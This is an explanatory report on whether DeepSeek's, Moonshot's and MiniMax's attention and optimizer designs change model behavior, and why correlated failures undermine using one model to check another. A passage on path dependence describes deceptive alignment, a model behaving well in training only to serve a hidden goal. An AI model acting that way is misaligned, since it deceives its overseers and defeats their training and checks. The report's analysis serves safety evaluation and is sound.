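# Architecture and Optimizer Differences among Chinese Frontier Models, and Whether They Make Models Behave Differently

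## Why might two models trained on the same data behave differently?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Nearly all such models descend from the transformer, a design Google researchers published in 2017. Several Chinese developers have departed from the usual version and published how they did it. DeepSeek compresses attention, the part of the transformer that draws on earlier text, and makes it skip some of that text. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, trains with an unusual update rule called Muon. MiniMax built models around a substitute for attention that needs less computation. These choices are mostly meant to cut costs. Whether they also change how a model behaves, given the same training text and training goal, matters because companies use one model to check another's work, and the check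 is of little use if both go wrong on the same inputs.

### How a model takes shape

A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention compares each token with every earlier token and mixes in information from the ones that match best, and then a small network processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The architecture is the sequence of calculations that the model performs. Those calculations use stored multipliers called weights, many billions of them in a large model, which are set during training.

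In pretraining, developers start from random weights and run the model over an enormous body of text. The loss measures how badly it predicts: it is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came next. A q of one half costs 0.69 and a q of one quarter costs 1.39. The gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved a little. The optimizer is the rule that turns the gradient into a step:

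new weights = old weights − η · P · g

Here g is the gradient, η is the learning rate (the size of the step), and P is a matrix called the preconditioner, which rescales or mixes the entries of g. Plain gradient descent has no P. Much of the difference between optimizers comes from their choice of P.

In post-training, the developer adjusts the pretrained model using examples of good answers and rewards for responses that people or automatic checks rate highly. Much of a chatbot's manner, including when it refuses, comes from this stage.

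Five things determine the finished model: the data, the objective (what counts as success in training), the architecture, the optimizer and the random seed (the number that sets the starting weights and the order of the data). "Optimizer" here means a whole recipe, including batching, explicit regularization (such as a penalty that keeps weights small) and training time. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) lists these three as separate parts of the pipeline, and its results show that they matter as much as which optimizer is used.

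### Dispositions and abilities

An ability is something a model can do, such as solving an integral. A disposition is a stable tendency to act a certain way in a class of situations, such as a tendency to refuse, to give way when a user pushes back, or to cheat on a task when cheating is easy. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) makes the same distinction, using the terms "capabilities" and "propensities". More ability rarely hurts, so a test of ability needs only a scale of difficulty. But the same level of risk aversion can be too low for one task and too high for another, so the battery gives each item an interval of suitable values on a scale from −3 to +3. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues that evaluation has focused too much on capabilities, since other things also predict behavior.

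Comparisons of architectures and optimizers usually report loss or benchmark scores, which measure ability. Two models with similar scores on every benchmark can still respond differently when someone asks for help with a borderline request, so these scores are not enough to show whether the models behave alike.

### Many solutions fit the same data

Training on the same data can produce different models because many settings of a network's weights reach almost the same loss. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many different predictors that do about equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. The usual validation test does not distinguish between these predictors, so the pipeline returns an arbitrary one.

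D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a more familiar failure, in which a model relies on a misleading pattern in its training data. One skin-lesion classifier, for example, relied on the ink marks that surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks did predict cancer in the training images, so every well-trained copy of that classifier should rely on them too. With underspecification, copies that score equally well on the ordinary test set behave differently on new kinds of input. The researchers looked for this in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health-record prediction. They varied only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, then ran stress tests, which probe behavior that the ordinary test set does not cover. The copies diverged in all four fields.

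Training data can leave a model's behavior undetermined, much as x + y = 10 leaves x and y undetermined. The equation has fewer constraints than unknowns, whereas a language model may see more tokens in training than it has weights. Its behavior can still be undetermined because people use it on prompts unlike anything in the training text. Suppose, for illustration, that every harmful request in the post-training data is blunt and every harmless one is polite. The rules "refuse harmful requests" and "refuse blunt requests" then fit the data equally well, but a model that learned the first would refuse a politely worded harmful request, while a model that learned the second would answer it.

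When several rules fit the training data equally well, the learner's inductive bias determines which one it learns. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger gives an example in his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* A classifier learns to separate blue shapes of one form from red shapes of another, and is then tested on the same shapes with the colors swapped. It could sort by color or by shape, since both worked perfectly in training, but Hubinger says it always sorts by color.

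Underdetermination makes it possible for models to diverge, but doesn't make it likely. If every network is biased toward color, then a thousand networks will agree on inputs that the data left entirely open. They may also agree on something bad. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) points to a theory of learning in which a simpler, less accurate model can be favored over a complex, accurate one, and warns that this kind of bias could favor simplistic and dangerous substitutes for human values. Whether a change of architecture or optimizer matters therefore depends on whether it shifts the bias enough for training to reach a different solution.

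### The case that the optimizer matters

Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that the choice of optimizer can change which solution a network learns. They criticize the habit of comparing optimizers only on speed, which comes from convex optimization, where the loss is shaped like a bowl and every sensible optimizer reaches the same lowest level. A neural network's loss surface has many valleys. Early in training, the weights jump between valleys before settling in one, and different optimizers take different paths through this stage, so they can settle in different valleys. Pascanu and colleagues do not dispute the evidence that large networks tend to reach similarly good loss wherever they end up, but they argue that solutions with equal loss can still differ in other properties.

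A network's architecture determines which functions it could compute, and the optimizer and data determine which of those functions training can reach. For example, a recurrent network, an older design, can in theory carry out any computation if it has suitable weights. But for some computations the gradient fades to almost nothing as it passes back through the network, so gradient-based training may never find those weights.

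A preconditioner P could affect the solution by making the network sparse, meaning that most of its weights are near zero. If P multiplies each weight's gradient by a power of that weight's size, small weights barely move while large ones keep moving. Training then fits the data with a few large weights and leaves the rest close to zero, even though the data and architecture are unchanged. Other optimizers use a P that mixes gradient entries, so the step for one weight also depends on the gradients of other weights. Pascanu and colleagues expect these optimizers to produce more compact internal representations and less forgetting, and they support this with small experiments on images of handwritten digits.

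The paper addresses two objections to its own argument. The first is that any effect of an optimizer might also be achieved by changing the architecture, so there is no need to use the optimizer for it. The paper accepts this. For anyone comparing models, this means that architecture and optimizer are partly interchangeable sources of bias, and a study that changes both at once cannot separate their effects. The second objection is that a learner should get its behavior from data rather than from built-in biases. The paper replies that such biases are unavoidable, so it is better to know what they are. This is a good argument that optimizers *can* matter, but it doesn't estimate how much they matter in a model with hundreds of billions of weights, and it provides little information about dispositions such as refusal.

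### The case that data decide

James Betker (2023) takes the contrary view in *The "it" in AI models is the dataset*, a blog post written after almost a year of training generative models at OpenAI. He reports that nearly every model with enough weights and training time converges to the same point when trained on the same dataset, and that image generators built on quite different networks produce the same pictures. He concludes that behavior is "determined by your dataset, nothing else." The post contains no measurements, so the claim rests on his experience as a practitioner.

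In *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained different diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step, on the same dataset of small photographs. They then started each model from identical noise and scored how often the resulting pictures matched. The pictures were nearly identical across architectures and training procedures, even when the models had enough data to produce new images instead of copying old ones. Two other families of image generator, GANs and VAEs, showed no such agreement when trained on a common dataset. The agreement therefore seems to need the diffusion objective as well as the data, which counts against the claim that "nothing else" matters. Diffusion training has one specific correct output at every noise level, which leaves little room for models to differ. Next-token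 prediction also has one best answer wherever the training text is plentiful, but it doesn't push models toward the same answer on prompts that the text hardly covers.

The best evidence for language models comes from Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*. They collected more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are snapshots of models during training, and plotted each model's loss on one body of text against its loss on another or on benchmark questions. The points from one training setup fall on a smooth curve. Changing the pretraining data moved the curve substantially. The curve hardly moved when they changed model size or optimizer settings, or when they replaced Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, which reads text through a running summary of fixed size instead of using attention. This implies that two models that share their data and reach similar training loss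 will score about the same on later tests. They suggest that common architectures may have very similar inductive biases. However, the models they trained themselves were small, at around 420 million weights, and they measured only ability. An average loss over nine benchmarks could stay the same while the answers to a particular kind of request changed.

A more theoretical line of support comes from Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. SGD, stochastic gradient descent, is gradient descent on small random batches of data. Imagine doing without it. Draw weights at random, discard the network unless it happens to fit all the training data, and repeat. Each surviving network computes some function f, and the chance that a survivor computes f is

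P(f | data) = P(f) / P(data)

where P(f) is the chance that random weights give f in the first place, and P(data) is the total chance of all functions that fit. No optimizer appears anywhere in this. Mingard and colleagues estimated these chances with a mathematical approximation, then trained between ten thousand and a million real networks per setting and counted how often each function turned up. They identified a function by the labels it gave to a set of test examples.

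The two sets of frequencies agreed closely across several kinds of network, and for both SGD and four of its variants, including Adam, the forerunner of today's standard AdamW. Among functions that fit the data perfectly, some were hundreds of orders of magnitude more likely than others to be drawn at random, and nearly all the probability fell on simple functions that generalize well. Training found those same functions. Switching optimizers had a small but measurable effect, which Mingard and colleagues call second-order.

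People often cite this result alongside Betker's claim, but it supports only the half that plays down the optimizer. Architecture still matters because it determines how weights map to functions, and P(f) depends on that map. When Mingard and colleagues added a pooling step to one image network, the most accurate function became more probable both when weights were drawn at random and when the network was trained. The setting was also far from that of a modern language model, with two-class problems, small datasets, and training that stopped once the network got every training example right.

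Das and colleagues trained an image classifier while varying the scale of its random starting weights. It reached over 99.5% accuracy on its training pictures at every scale they tried. With plain SGD at a low learning rate, however, its accuracy on new pictures ranged from 85.0% down to 58.6%, depending only on the scale. Under the same conditions, the spread was 4.3 points for Adam, 4.7 for AdamW and 4.0 for Muon. The choice of optimizer can therefore affect how much the starting weights influence the finished network. But a well-tuned SGD recipe reduced the spread to zero, with 94.2% accuracy. Competent recipes may differ much less from one another than from careless ones, which frontier developers do not use.

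### Path dependence

Alignment researchers discuss the same disagreement in terms of path dependence. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, by Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger, defines this as how sensitive a model's final behavior is to the details of its training. When path dependence is high, small changes early in training can lead to a different final model, while low path dependence means that similar training processes reach essentially the same solution.

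Hubinger collects evidence for both high and low path dependence. As evidence for high path dependence, researchers fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, several times on identical data and got models that sometimes generalized alike and sometimes quite differently. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, one run of a setup can succeed and the next learn nothing. Evidence for low path dependence includes grokking, in which a network does poorly on an arithmetic task for a very long time and then learns the exact algorithm, which suggests that the earlier part of training didn't affect the result. The results of Mingard and colleagues also support low path dependence. Hubinger leaned slightly toward low path dependence but considered both plausible. Hebbar and Hubinger stay mostly agnostic, and one reader commented on their post that the answer surely differs between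 training processes. That seems right, and it fits the evidence above, in which plain pretraining looks steadier than reinforcement learning.

Hubinger is interested in this because he worries about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training only because doing so serves some other goal. Such a model would look the same in training as an honest one, so inductive bias would determine which one a developer gets. If path dependence is low, laboratories with similar methods should all get the same kind. If it is high, results could vary between laboratories, and one company's safety findings might not apply to a competitor that copied its method loosely.

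There are two reasons to be cautious about applying these ideas to the Chinese designs. First, Hebbar and Hubinger list variation between seeds and sensitivity to small changes in setup as separate properties, and only conjecture that they are correlated. Second, architecture could still matter even if path dependence is low. If training always finds the simplest solution that fits the data, a different architecture may change which solution is simplest.

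### Why it matters whether models fail together

Suppose a company has a second model review the first, and each fails on a share p of inputs. Write 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Each model's result then has variance p(1−p). The correlation r is the covariance of the two results divided by that variance, and the covariance is the chance that both fail minus p². Rearranging gives

P(both fail) = p² + r · p(1−p)

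With p at 5% and no correlation, both fail on 0.25% of inputs. With r at 0.5 the figure is 2.6%, ten times as much. The rarer the failure, the worse the damage:

| Each model fails on | Both fail, r = 0 | Both fail, r = 0.1 | Both fail, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25% | 0.7% | 2.6% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.11% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.05% |

In the bottom row, a correlation of only 0.1 makes joint failure about a hundred times as common as it would be if the models failed independently. Rare and serious failures are the ones for which people want a second opinion.

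Software engineers learned decades ago that separately written programs can fail together more often than chance predicts. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, and the versions run side by side and take a majority vote, on the assumption that they fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide whether radar echoes warranted launching an interceptor missile. On a million random inputs, six programs never failed and the rest succeeded more than 99% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent, and on two inputs eight programs failed together.

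About half of the faults occurred in more than one program, and programs from different universities shared faults. Several programmers made the same geometry mistake, such as forgetting that three points lie on a line when the angle they form is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification. One explanation they offered is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and anyone can get them wrong. Because the programs were short and covered a single task, they concluded only that voting may help less than the theory predicts.

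*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Models from several companies wrote 48 working programs in three programming languages. There were 429 joint failures, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The paper's pairwise measure is the same r as in the formula. It is defined for 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems, and 87 of those pairs had an r of 1, meaning that both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Taking the majority vote of three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 per million inputs to 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting a single bad program that accounted for more than half of all failures. The worst trios still failed on 419 inputs, because a majority vote can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs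 share.

Models' errors are also highly correlated outside programming. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. These figures cannot be used directly in the formula because they measure the size and direction of errors, and even ideal forecasters' errors would be somewhat correlated, since the same unexpected events would surprise them all. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) avoids that problem by measuring how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one leaderboard of 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. On a second leaderboard of 349 models, sharing a base architecture raised agreement by about eight percentage points, though models with the same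 architecture often descend from the same released weights. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even across architectures and companies.

None of these studies can show what causes the agreement. Models from different companies differ in architecture but share much of their training text, and their post-training may push them toward similar behavior.

### What a good test needs

Only a matched comparison can separate these causes. It changes one factor, such as attention or the optimizer, and keeps the data, tokenizer, objective, size and post-training the same. Each version needs settings tuned for it, or the study compares a well-tuned version with a poorly tuned one, as the SGD results of Das and colleagues show. The versions should also reach about the same loss, because otherwise a difference in behavior may only reflect a difference in ability.

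The test then has to measure dispositions on inputs for which the training data don't determine the response, because that is where models that fit the data equally well can behave differently. Contrastive tests, one of the kinds D'Amour and colleagues describe, suit this well. The evaluator changes one feature of a prompt, such as its politeness, and checks whether the response changes when it should not.

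Finally, the study needs several seeds for each design. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) shows that runs that differ only in their seed make different predictions. If one design refuses 62% of borderline requests and another refuses 70%, but reruns of the first range from 58% to 71%, the eight-point gap is not evidence of a difference between the designs. For joint failures, the correlation r between runs with different designs should likewise be compared with the r between runs that differ only in their seed. If the two are equal, a second architecture protects against shared failure no better than a second run of the first one.

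## How does DeepSeek's compressed and sparse attention work?

DeepSeek's versions of attention store less information about earlier text, or read less of it. The model may therefore have less information when it predicts the next token, which is the most direct way an architecture could change behavior.

### Full attention and the KV cache

At each layer, the model holds one vector (a list of numbers) for every token. Full attention multiplies that vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The key works like a label, the query is what the model matches against the labels of earlier tokens, and the value is the content that passes along when the match is good. For token t, the model takes the dot product of its query with the key of every token j up to t, and a function called softmax turns these scores into weights:

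weight of j = exp(q_t · k_j / √d) / Σ_s exp(q_t · k_s / √d)

Here d is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and the sum runs over every token s from the first to t. The output for token t is the sum of these tokens' values, each multiplied by its weight. If three tokens have scaled scores of 2, 0 and 0, the first gets a weight of about 0.79 and the others about 0.11 each. An exponential is never zero, so every earlier token gets a nonzero weight.

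A layer runs many of these comparisons in parallel. Each one is called a head and has its own queries, keys and values. DeepSeek-V3, the company's main model of late 2024, has 128 heads of width 128 in each of its 61 layers.

A model writes one token at a time, and the keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same because they don't depend on later tokens. The model therefore keeps them in memory, in the KV cache, instead of recomputing them at every step. With V3's dimensions, uncompressed attention would store 128 × 128 numbers for each token's keys and the same amount for its values, or 32,768 numbers per layer. Over 61 layers, that is about two million numbers per token. At two bytes each, a conversation of 128,000 tokens would take up about 500 gigabytes, more than a single AI chip holds. Computation grows even faster than memory because each new token must be compared with all the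 earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the total work.

### Multi-head latent attention

Multi-head latent attention (MLA) makes each token's entry in the cache shorter. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how. For each token, a layer starts from a vector h of 7,168 numbers and computes:

- c = W₁h, a compressed "latent" vector of 512 numbers
- keys = W₂c and values = W₃c, which expand the latent vector into 16,384 numbers of keys and 16,384 of values for the 128 heads
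- p = RoPE(W₄h), 64 numbers that carry the token's position and that all heads share

The W's are learned matrices. Each head's key is its own 128 numbers from the second step followed by the 64 positional ones. Only c and p go into the cache, so the model stores 512 + 64 = 576 numbers per token per layer. That is 1/57 of the earlier 32,768, and the cache for the same 128,000-token conversation takes up about 9 gigabytes.

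The model can compare a query directly with the stored latent vectors instead of expanding them all again at each step, which would use up much of the time saved. A head's score for an earlier token is q · (W₂c), which equals (W₂ᵀq) · c, so the model can transform the query once and use the result with every stored vector. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of how fast language models can generate text, notes that the value matrix folds into the layer's output matrix in the same way.

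This shortcut is also why the model stores position separately. RoPE (rotary positional embedding) rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position, so that scores reflect the distance between two tokens. If the model rotated the expanded keys, the rotation between q and W₂ would differ for every distance, and no single transformed query would work for all the stored vectors. The model therefore puts position into 64 extra numbers and leaves the other 512 unrotated.

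The 57-fold saving overstates the loss of information. In uncompressed attention, all 32,768 numbers come from the same 7,168-number vector, so they can't carry more than 7,168 independent quantities. MLA lowers that ceiling to 576. Every earlier token still has its own entry that the model can attend to, but all 128 heads must work from the same short summary of it. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, performance remains comparable to that of standard attention. If MLA affects behavior at all, I would look for the effect in details of a token's context that matter to only a few heads, since the short vector has the least room for those. I infer this from the arithmetic, not from an experiment.

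### DeepSeek Sparse Attention

MLA makes the entries smaller, but the model still reads all of them. DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA), which the company describes in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), limits how many it reads. A small module called the lightning indexer first gives every earlier token s a score for the current token t:

I(t, s) = Σ_j w_j(t) · ReLU(q_j(t) · k(s))

The indexer has a few heads j of its own, each with a query q_j(t), while each earlier token has one indexer key k(s). ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights w_j(t) are computed from the current token, so a head's influence on the score can vary with context. The model then keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores and runs ordinary MLA only on those. All 128 attention heads in the layer use the same selected tokens.

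At the end of a 128,000-token text, the main attention reads about one token in 64. For a text of length L, its computation falls from the order of L² to the order of L × 2,048. The indexer still has to score every pair of tokens, but each score takes little compute because the indexer has few heads and can calculate in 8-bit precision. The cache stays the same size because a later token may use an entry that the current one skips.

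DeepSeek started V3.2 from the base version of V3.1-Terminus, an existing model with full attention over the MLA cache, and added the indexer in two stages. In the first, the engineers froze the rest of the model and trained the indexer to imitate its attention. They summed the attention weights across all heads, rescaled the totals to sum to one, and used the result as a target distribution p. The indexer's loss was the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ p ln(p / softmax(I)), which is zero when the softmax of the indexer's scores equals p. This stage took only 1,000 steps and 2.1 billion tokens.

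In the second stage, DeepSeek switched on the selection and trained both the main model and the indexer for another 15,000 steps, or 944 billion tokens. The main model learned only from next-token prediction, and the indexer only from its imitation loss. Post-training also used sparse attention. The procedure changes little besides attention, so V3.1-Terminus and V3.2-Exp, the experimental first release, are an unusually close pair for comparing behavior.

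#### What a selection of 2,048 tokens leaves out

DSA gives a weight of exactly zero in that layer to any token ranked below 2,048th, whereas full attention gives even unimportant tokens a tiny weight. An indexer that matched its target p perfectly would keep every token to which any single head gives at least a sixteenth of its attention. If one of the 128 heads gives a token a fraction a of its attention, that token's share of p is at least a/128. Since all shares add up to one, at most 128/a tokens can have a share that large, which is 2,048 tokens when a = 1/16.

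A perfect indexer would therefore drop only weak connections. Many weak connections could still matter together, for example when hundreds of small hints over a long conversation suggest that a user is a child. A real indexer also makes mistakes. In the second training stage, its loss covers only the tokens it selected, so training doesn't directly correct it for leaving out a token it should have kept.

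Suppose a company's instructions at the start of a very long session forbid the model to discuss a customer's debts, and much later the user asks an indirect question about the debts. If the indexer ranks those instructions too low in some layer, they have no direct influence in that layer. They may still affect the answer through another layer, or through later tokens whose vectors have already absorbed their content. But a rule could lose its influence abruptly, whereas under full attention its influence would fade. This is an inference from the design, and nothing in the training procedure shows how often it happens.

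The selection has no effect while the text is shorter than 2,048 tokens, because it keeps every token. Refusal tests often use prompts of a few sentences. If V3.2 responds to those differently from its predecessor, and the answer is also short, the difference must come from training rather than skipped text.

### The hybrid in DeepSeek-V4

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) introduces two models, V4-Pro with 1.6 trillion weights and V4-Flash with 284 billion. Both shorten the cache by combining several tokens into each entry, and both alternate between two kinds of attention layer.

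Compressed Sparse Attention (CSA) produces one entry of 512 numbers for every four tokens. Each entry mixes eight tokens, the current block of four and the block before it, so neighboring entries overlap. The mixing weights come from a softmax and differ for each of the 512 numbers. One number may come mainly from the third token and the next mainly from the seventh, which lets an entry preserve more than a plain average would. An indexer like the one in V3.2 then selects which entries to read, 1,024 in V4-Pro and 512 in V4-Flash.

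Heavily Compressed Attention (HCA) merges each group of 128 tokens into a single entry, without overlap. The compressed sequence is short enough for the model to attend to all of it, so HCA needs no indexer. The first two layers of V4-Flash attend only to recent text. Of the other 41, 21 use CSA and 20 use HCA, according to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026).

In both kinds of layer, the model also attends to the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, partly because a token can use only finished blocks before it and would otherwise miss the tokens closest to it. The table gives figures for one layer at a context of 131,072 tokens (128K). It excludes the indexers' keys and the storage for the latest 128 tokens.

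| Kind of layer | Numbers stored per token | Entries read for a new token | One entry covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed, with V3's dimensions | 32,768 | 131,072 | 1 token |
| MLA in V3 | 576 | 131,072 | 1 token |
| MLA with DSA in V3.2 | 576 | 2,048 | 1 token |
| CSA in V4-Pro | 128 | 1,024, plus 128 recent tokens | 8 tokens, overlapping |
| HCA in V4-Pro | 4 | 1,024, plus 128 recent tokens | 128 tokens |

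DeepSeek estimates that, at a context of one million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per generated token and 10% of the cache that V3.2 needs, even though it uses more weights for each token. V4-Flash needs 10% of the computation and 7% of the cache. About half of V4-Pro's layers store 128 numbers per token and half store four, so the average is roughly 65, or 11% of V3.2's 576. Compression therefore accounts for nearly all of V4-Pro's cache reduction. The drop in computation also comes partly from lower numerical precision, which improves hardware efficiency but has little to do with how attention works.

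#### What V4 reaches only in summary

No attention layer in V4 can read an individual cache entry for a token more than 128 positions back. *Adapting Tree-Structured Speculative Decoding to DeepSeek-V4 for Efficient Inference* (2026) likewise notes that the cache is no longer a collection of independent per-token records. Sebastian Raschka, who publishes guides to model designs, also describes the compression of older text as the drawback of these savings.

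Compression affects short conversations too, unlike the selection in V3.2. Once V4-Pro has written a few paragraphs in reply to a one-line question, the question is outside the window of 128 recent tokens, and the model can attend to it only through compressed entries. Selection in V4-Pro starts to matter later, at around 4,000 tokens, when there are more than 1,024 CSA entries to choose from.

A small word can reverse an instruction, as "not" does in "do not send the email". An HCA entry compresses 128 tokens into 512 numbers, so it might preserve the instruction's topic but lose the "not". A CSA layer could still recover the word if its indexer selects the right entry. The uncompressed window can also carry information forward by up to 128 tokens per layer, though the signal weakens with distance. V4 might therefore be a little more prone than a full-attention model to follow the gist of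 old instructions but miss their exact terms. This prediction is based only on the design and has not been established, and training may well teach the model to keep such words.

DeepSeek's tests suggest that much of the detail survives compression. On MRCR, which tests whether a model can find particular passages in a long text, V4-Pro performs steadily up to 128,000 tokens and then declines. At one million tokens it scores 83.5, against 76.3 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 92.9 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The test does not separate the effect of compression from the difficulty of longer texts. It also doesn't measure whether a model still follows an old instruction without being reminded, because each question tells the model which passage to find.

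V4 was trained under these restrictions from early on. V4-Flash attended to every compressed entry for the first trillion tokens of its training and used sparse selection for most of the remaining 31 trillion. V3.2 took most of its weights from a model trained with full attention. If sparse attention affects which solution training finds, the effect is more likely to appear in V4 than in V3.2. But V4 also has new training data and a new optimizer, Muon, so comparing the two models would not isolate the effect of sparse attention.

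### Hyper-connections

V4 also changes how information passes between layers. In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its output F(x) to its input x, giving x_new = x + F(x). Hyper-connections replace the single vector x with several parallel ones, four in V4, and update them as X_new = BX + C·F(AX). A combines the four vectors into one input for the layer, C distributes the layer's output among them, and B mixes them. According to *mHC* (2025), unrestricted mixing makes signals diverge as they pass through many layers, which destabilizes training. Manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC) solve this by requiring B to have no negative entries and rows and columns that each sum to one, so B can average the vectors but not amplify them. The model can still access all the earlier text it could before this change, so any effect on behavior would have to come through the inductive bias.

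### The design DeepSeek now uses

DeepSeek has already dropped the V4 hybrid. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a 40-layer model in which the first two layers read only recent text and the rest use a revised form of CSA. This form compresses the text less than the original, with each entry covering two tokens in the first half of the network and one in the second. The model saves memory by sharing a cache between layers and storing the entries in about four bits per number.

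This changes where information can get lost. In V3.2, each layer makes its own selection, so one layer can read text that another missed. In the second half of V4.1-Flash, the first layer scores all the earlier text and picks a pool of up to 16,384 candidates. The later layers can choose only from that pool, and most of them reuse an earlier layer's selection. If the first indexer leaves an instruction out of the pool, the later layers can't read it directly either, unless it is among the most recent tokens. The second half also reads older text in the form it had halfway through the network, so the shared cache lacks any information about that text that only the upper layers would have computed. Both points are deductions from the design, and DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash performs better overall than V4-Flash.

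When the model resumes a saved conversation, it saves computation by rebuilding part of its record of recent text only approximately. Its internal calculations for the same conversation can therefore differ slightly depending on where the saved part ended. DeepSeek found that this barely affects answer quality.

DeepSeek (2026) announced that from September 14, 2026, it would send all V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash until V4.1-Pro was ready. Tests that requested V4-Pro through DeepSeek's own service after that date may therefore have measured a model with different attention.

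## How does linear attention work, and why did MiniMax drop it?

DeepSeek's designs shrink the KV cache or read less of it, but the cache still grows with the text. Linear attention replaces the cache with a fixed-size summary. A linear attention layer can therefore permanently lose earlier text, whereas a sparse layer keeps it in the cache but may not read it. MiniMax built two generations of models mostly from linear attention, went back to full attention, and then moved to sparse attention. Moonshot, by contrast, used linear attention in three quarters of the layers of its largest model.

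### From a growing cache to a fixed state

Full attention passes each score q · k through an exponential and divides by the sum of the results. Suppose a layer skips both steps and uses the raw score as the weight. The output for token t is then

o_t = Σ_j v_j (k_j · q_t)

where the sum runs over all tokens up to t. The query is the same in every term, so it can move outside the sum:

o_t = (Σ_j v_j k_jᵀ) q_t = S_t q_t

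Each product v_j k_jᵀ is a matrix, and S_t is the sum of these matrices. When a new token arrives, the layer updates the sum and discards the token's key and value:

S_t = S_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ

Full attention can't use this shortcut because exp(q · k) doesn't split into one finite list of numbers that depends on q and another that depends on k. Many versions of linear attention pass the queries and keys through another function instead and keep the division. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) proves that such a head, with dimension d, amounts to a recurrent network with a state of d² + d numbers. The extra d numbers hold the running sum of keys used in the division.

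MiniMax's first large model of this kind, MiniMax-Text-01, has 64 heads of dimension 128. Each linear layer therefore keeps a fixed state of 64 × 128 × 128 numbers, about a million, however long the text is. Each full-attention layer instead keeps a cache that grows by 2,048 numbers per token. The cache is smaller than the state until the text reaches 512 tokens, but at a million tokens it is about 2,000 times as large. Linear attention becomes faster later, at around 8,000 tokens, according to the work that *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) draws on.

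### The delta rule

When S is a plain sum, the layer adds a new value to the old one instead of replacing it. In a toy layer whose keys are pairs of numbers and whose values are single numbers, S is also a pair. Early in a text, Alice is in room 12, and the layer writes 12 under the key (1, 0), which makes S equal to (12, 0). Later Alice moves to room 30, and the layer writes 30 under the same key. S becomes (42, 0), and a query for Alice's room returns 42, a room the text never mentioned.

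The delta rule compares the new value with what the state already returns for that key, and writes only the difference:

S_t = S_{t−1} + β_t (v_t − S_{t−1}k_t) k_tᵀ

β_t is a write strength between 0 and 1. At the second write, the state returns 12, which is 18 less than the new value, 30. With β = 1, the new state is (30, 0), so room 30 has replaced room 12. With β = 0.5, the query would return 21, halfway between the two room numbers. Researchers call a layer with this update DeltaNet, and SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI hardware, describes Moonshot's version as an adaptation of it.

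The replacement leaves other facts unchanged only if their keys are at right angles to the key being written. Suppose the layer writes Bob's room, 7, under the key (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with Alice's. Before the write, that key returns 0.6 × 30 = 18, so the difference is −11 and S becomes (23.4, −8.8). A query for Bob then correctly returns 7, but a query for Alice returns 23.4 instead of 30.

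### Kimi Delta Attention

The delta rule removes old content only when something new arrives under a similar key. To make the rest fade, designers multiply the state by a number slightly below one at each step. In lightning attention, the linear attention in MiniMax's models, the decay rate differs between layers. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) describes another hybrid model built with lightning attention, in which the decay is fixed regardless of the text. Gated DeltaNet instead computes the number, α, from each token and applies it to the whole state.

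Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) has a separate α for each dimension of the key, which researchers call a channel. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) writes the update in two steps, in slightly different notation:

S′ = S_{t−1} Diag(α_t)

S_t = S′ + β_t (v_t − S′k_t) k_tᵀ

Diag(α_t) is a matrix with the α's on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If S is (30, 7) and α is (0.99, 0.5), the first step turns S into (29.7, 3.5). Content in the first channel takes about 69 tokens to lose half its strength, while the second channel loses half at every token. With a single α, the layer couldn't keep one while forgetting the other. If all the α's are equal, KDA reduces to Gated DeltaNet. The write strength β is still a single number, so KDA can vary how fast each channel decays but not how strongly it writes to each one.

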